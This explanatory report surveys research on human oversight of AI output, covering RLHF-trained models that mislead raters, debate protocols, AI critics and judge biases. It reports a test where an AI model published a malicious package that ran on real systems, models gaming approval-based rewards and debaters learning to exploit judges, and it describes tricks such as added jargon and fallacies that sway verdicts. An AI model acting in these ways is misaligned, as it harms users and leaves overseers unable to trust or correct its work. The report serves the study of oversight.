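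Chance mattered even more in the xz affair. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the performance of an unrelated program when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to the backdoor before it had reached most stable versions of Linux. If the backdoor had been faster, he might never have looked. Checking contributors' records or requiring two people to approve each change might not have stopped Jia Tan, who had a good record and was trusted to approve changes.

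Still, having a human gatekeeper probably helped. In a separate test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software library, where it did not need a maintainer's approval. The package ran on 15 real systems before the library removed it.

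## Protocols for people who judge AI output

Raters who wrongly approve AI answers can do wider damage than a maintainer who wrongly accepts a change to one project, because companies train models on those ratings and the mistakes can carry over into everything a model writes later. Researchers have tested several oversight protocols meant to make such judgements more accurate. The best studied is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge.

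### When training rewards approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how training a model on human approval affects the people who judge its output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program learns from people's ratings to predict what they will approve of, and the model then learns to write what that program scores highly.

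One small model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded code that passed two very simple tests. The test results matched people's verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts matched each other.

Next, 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They accepted wrong work at these rates:

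| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained one's, so they had not become careless. Nobody had told either model to mislead anyone. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

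These models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. Since then, researchers have looked for rewards that a bad answer is less likely to earn. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback. It also describes another 2026 experiment, in which similar training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters also learnt to exploit the judge. Both experiments used AI judges, so they don't show whether the trained models would mislead people less.

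### How an opponent exposes a weak argument

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. If so, an AI that learns to win debates would learn to tell the truth, and a judge could supervise systems that know far more than the judge does.

An example comes from Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. In a science-fiction story, an alien ship has captured some passengers, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. One answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters. The other is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are chasing them. A debate could go like this:

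1. The debater for the bounty hunters quotes the ship as saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The quotation is genuine.
2. The same debater adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, so the masters are probably bounty hunters.
3. The opponent points out that a step is missing, because nothing in the story connects the masters with bounty hunters. It also quotes the ship as saying that they only want to question and examine the passengers.

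A judge who hasn't read the story can't confirm that it never mentions bounty hunters. But if it did, the first debater could win by quoting a single line, so the failure to quote one is evidence that it doesn't. A lone adviser who argued for the bounty hunters would never have been challenged to produce that line.

An invented quotation is easier to catch. In some experiments, software compares each quotation with the source and marks the ones that match exactly.

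### From null results to better judgements

Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate. They hired professional writers to argue both sides, and gave 16 judges access to the passage and up to five minutes per judgement. With only short extracts to guide them, the judges got 74.8% of the questions right and 17.5% wrong, and skipped the rest. When they also read arguments and counter-arguments, they got 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Parrish and colleagues had also found no benefit in an earlier experiment with one argument per side, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022).

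These judges could look things up in the passage, which left less for the debaters to add. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the passage from the judges. The debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, could reveal short quotations that the software certified as genuine. Other sessions had a single adviser, randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Judges did better with debate, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison is imperfect because the single-adviser sessions started months after the debates and six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team.

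*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the system picked the one it rated most persuasive. Judges were 88% accurate, close to the accuracy of people who can read the whole story.

Later experiments used factual claims instead of fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half chosen for their mainstream views and half for their sceptical ones, to judge claims about Covid-19. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic.

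| Experiment | Debaters | Judges right without help | With debate | With one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63% before debate, 61% before advice | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% before debate, 51% before advice | 58% | 49% |

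In all these experiments, one debater was told to defend a false answer, so the experiments tested debate against deliberate attempts to mislead, not just honest mistakes. But none of the debaters had a hidden aim of its own.

The gains are smaller in the experiments on facts. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges using debate finished less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing. They had started below 50%, so even random changes of mind would have raised their score. Combining people's votes, with more weight for confident voters, worked better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

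Debate may hold up better than a single adviser as AI becomes more persuasive. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when people judged single advisers. Skilled humans arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4, which was bad at lying.

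Debate also gives judges a better sense of when they might be wrong. Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their answers, and that 94% of those answers were right. A company could act on those answers and send the rest to an expert.

### Is debate better than just believing the AI?

The lone adviser in these experiments was wrong half the time. Real AI systems are usually right, which makes them harder to improve on. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol helped human judges do better than they did when a leading model simply gave them its best answer.

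In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with an early version of ChatGPT's model, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. Neither group did better than if they had accepted everything the model said, even though it was not trying to mislead them.

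Judges with a high accuracy score can therefore still make more mistakes than an overseer who accepts everything. Suppose an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, so that accepting everything leads to five mistakes. If judges using debate are right 88% of the time, whether the AI's answer is right or wrong, they would accept only 0.6 of the five wrong answers on average, but reject about 11 of the 95 right ones. Debate would more than double the total number of mistakes. It could still be worthwhile before an irreversible action such as deleting a database, where accepting bad work is far worse than rechecking good work. Judges who knew the AI's record might also reject fewer right answers.

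Most of these experiments also guaranteed that one of two answers was correct. An overseer has no such guarantee, and choosing the better of two bad plans offers little protection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) let its AI judges decide that both debaters were wrong, and human judges will need the same option.

### When debate fails

Khan and colleagues expect debate to work only when debaters can give the judge evidence the judge can verify. Without certified quotations, the debater for the false answer could invent a different story in which that answer was true. Similarly, if two AIs disagree about the result of an experiment and the overseer can't see the data, the overseer can only judge which side sounds better.

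The way a side presents its case can change the verdict even when both sides have the same evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates over who was guilty in short detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening point. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range about 3 to 14), whether or not it was accusing the right person.

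Real debates might show a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten arguments that had swayed at least one AI judge. But an AI that learnt from thousands of verdicts might find better tricks. Only 30% of participants could say which side the researchers had altered, and those participants chose that side less often than the others did (48%, compared with 63%).

Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may simply have been easier. Whether or not the order affected the results, swapping it for half the judges would be an easy precaution.

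Debate offers little protection against a mistake that everyone shares. Both debaters are often copies of the same model, and if that model and the judge have the same misconception, the debater for the true answer may not know there is anything to challenge. This danger follows from the design, and none of these experiments measured it directly in people, but there is some related evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest side had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 58% to 64% when seven different AI judges discussed a debate, but discussion among seven copies of one model did not help.

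Other failures have simpler remedies. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the argument that had just convinced them. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both cases.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A judge who writes down an answer first has to think about the question before the AI can influence them. The written answer also shows later whether the AI corrected a mistake or introduced one. Rahman and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues, and a third team all had every participant answer first. Their experiments show that this step isn't enough, but without a comparison group they can't show how much it helps.

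In 140 sessions of the Covid-19 experiment, the judge started out right and a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer. The judge ended up wrong in 71 of them. In another 83 sessions, the judge started out wrong and the adviser argued for the right answer, and the judge ended up right in 62. A rule against changing one's first answer would have prevented the 71 new mistakes but also blocked the 62 corrections. With a better AI, the rule would block more corrections, because the AI would argue for the right answer more often.

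Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the AI's record was entirely accurate, half accurate or entirely inaccurate. The results depended on whether people learnt the right answer after each conversation:

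| AI's record | Persuaded people, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted the bad adviser at least as much as the good one. When they got feedback, they learnt to resist the bad adviser and still benefited from the good one.

Overseers often have no correct answer to compare with. A company could mix in tasks whose answers it already knows and tell overseers immediately how they did. The experiment suggests that this could work, but also that a good record on the known tasks could lead overseers to trust the AI too much on the others. One participant received accurate advice in four conversations and then let the AI talk them out of a correct answer in the fifth.

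Answering first also takes time, because the judge has to do some of the work the AI was supposed to save. This may take only a minute for a short factual question, but for a large program it could mean writing much of the code. A developer could still write down what the program should do in a few important cases before looking at the code, as with the refund in the billing task.

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where GPT-4's errors were not deliberate, participants also gave their own estimate first. But they saw GPT-4's answer before they did their research, and the research made them more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. An independent first answer therefore also needs an independent search for evidence. Someone who had not seen the AI's answer could do that search, though this would take up a second person's time.

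### Hiding which system produced an answer

Blinding helped expose weak claims in the laboratory, and raters of AI output can also judge answers without knowing which system wrote them. This prevents them from favouring a famous model or their own company's, but it doesn't make a misleading answer less convincing. Wen and colleagues never told evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and the trained model still fooled them more often.

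Hiding an AI's involvement might change how people respond. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back more when they believed they were talking to a human. Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. They compared real conversations, so the AI may have been more persuasive because it argued better, not because of its label.

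Blinding also removes useful information. People in the experiment by Jones and colleagues could rely on the good adviser and resist the bad one only because they knew which adviser they were dealing with. If a company shuffled several anonymous systems, its overseers could not learn which one tended to be wrong. Blinding is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to everyday oversight of one system.

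Recchia and colleagues point out that a judge may be able to guess the AI's answer without seeing it, and then lean towards that answer. For instance, an official who checks whether a model is safe can assume that the model will say it is. A debate with assigned sides can at least hide which answer the AI would have given.

### Splitting the work into checkable parts

A person who can't judge a long answer as a whole may be able to judge each of its steps. The certified quotations in debate work this way, since software checks the wording and the judge decides what it means. Similarly, among people who explained their verdicts in Liu and colleagues' study, those who focused on physical evidence named the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Careful people may be more likely to focus on physical evidence, though, so telling everyone to do it might help less than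 the gap suggests.

The checks can fail if the wrong person or system chooses them. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the research questions that GPT-4 wrote did not help. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer. GPT-4's mistakes were unintentional, so a system trying to hide an error could presumably write even less helpful questions.

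People can choose poor checks too. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues usually wrote only a few simple tests for each program, while the official sets had 34 on average. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. Splitting up the work protects an overseer only if the parts cover what matters. The students might have done better with a list of required cases from someone who had not seen the code.

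Thorough checking is slow. Each participant in Recchia and colleagues' experiment spent roughly 16 hours on research. Courts have also tried structured checklists. Liu and colleagues report that these made different judges' decisions more consistent, but consistent decisions can still be wrong.

### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in another system's work and reports them to a human judge. It takes fewer resources than a debate because only one side needs an assistant, and an overseer can use it on ordinary work that has no obvious opposite answer. Claude was the critic for the student who exposed malicious code in AISI's test.

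There is less systematic evidence on people who use critics than on debate. Wen and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2024 and noted that most researchers had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Carro and colleagues ran a related experiment in which each person read a debate and then discussed the question with two AIs that had to argue for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 50% to 54% after the debate and to 57% after the discussion, but either gain could have been due to chance.

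An AI critic can also be wrong. It may invent a fault, which could lead the judge to reject good work or waste time investigating. When it misses a real fault, the judge may assume the work is sound. A critic built on the same model as the system it checks is more likely to miss the errors that system missed.

*Human AI Complementarity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that people and AI have different strengths, so combining their judgements should work better than using either alone. In practice it often hasn't. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, which is the kind of work overseers do.

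A well-known 2022 experiment seemed more encouraging, because people who questioned a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed it and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy raises the score without detecting any of the AI's mistakes, and it stops helping once the AI can correctly answer every question the person can.

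The review of 106 experiments found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone. AI help therefore seems most useful to people who already judge better than the AI, but these protocols are meant for people who don't.
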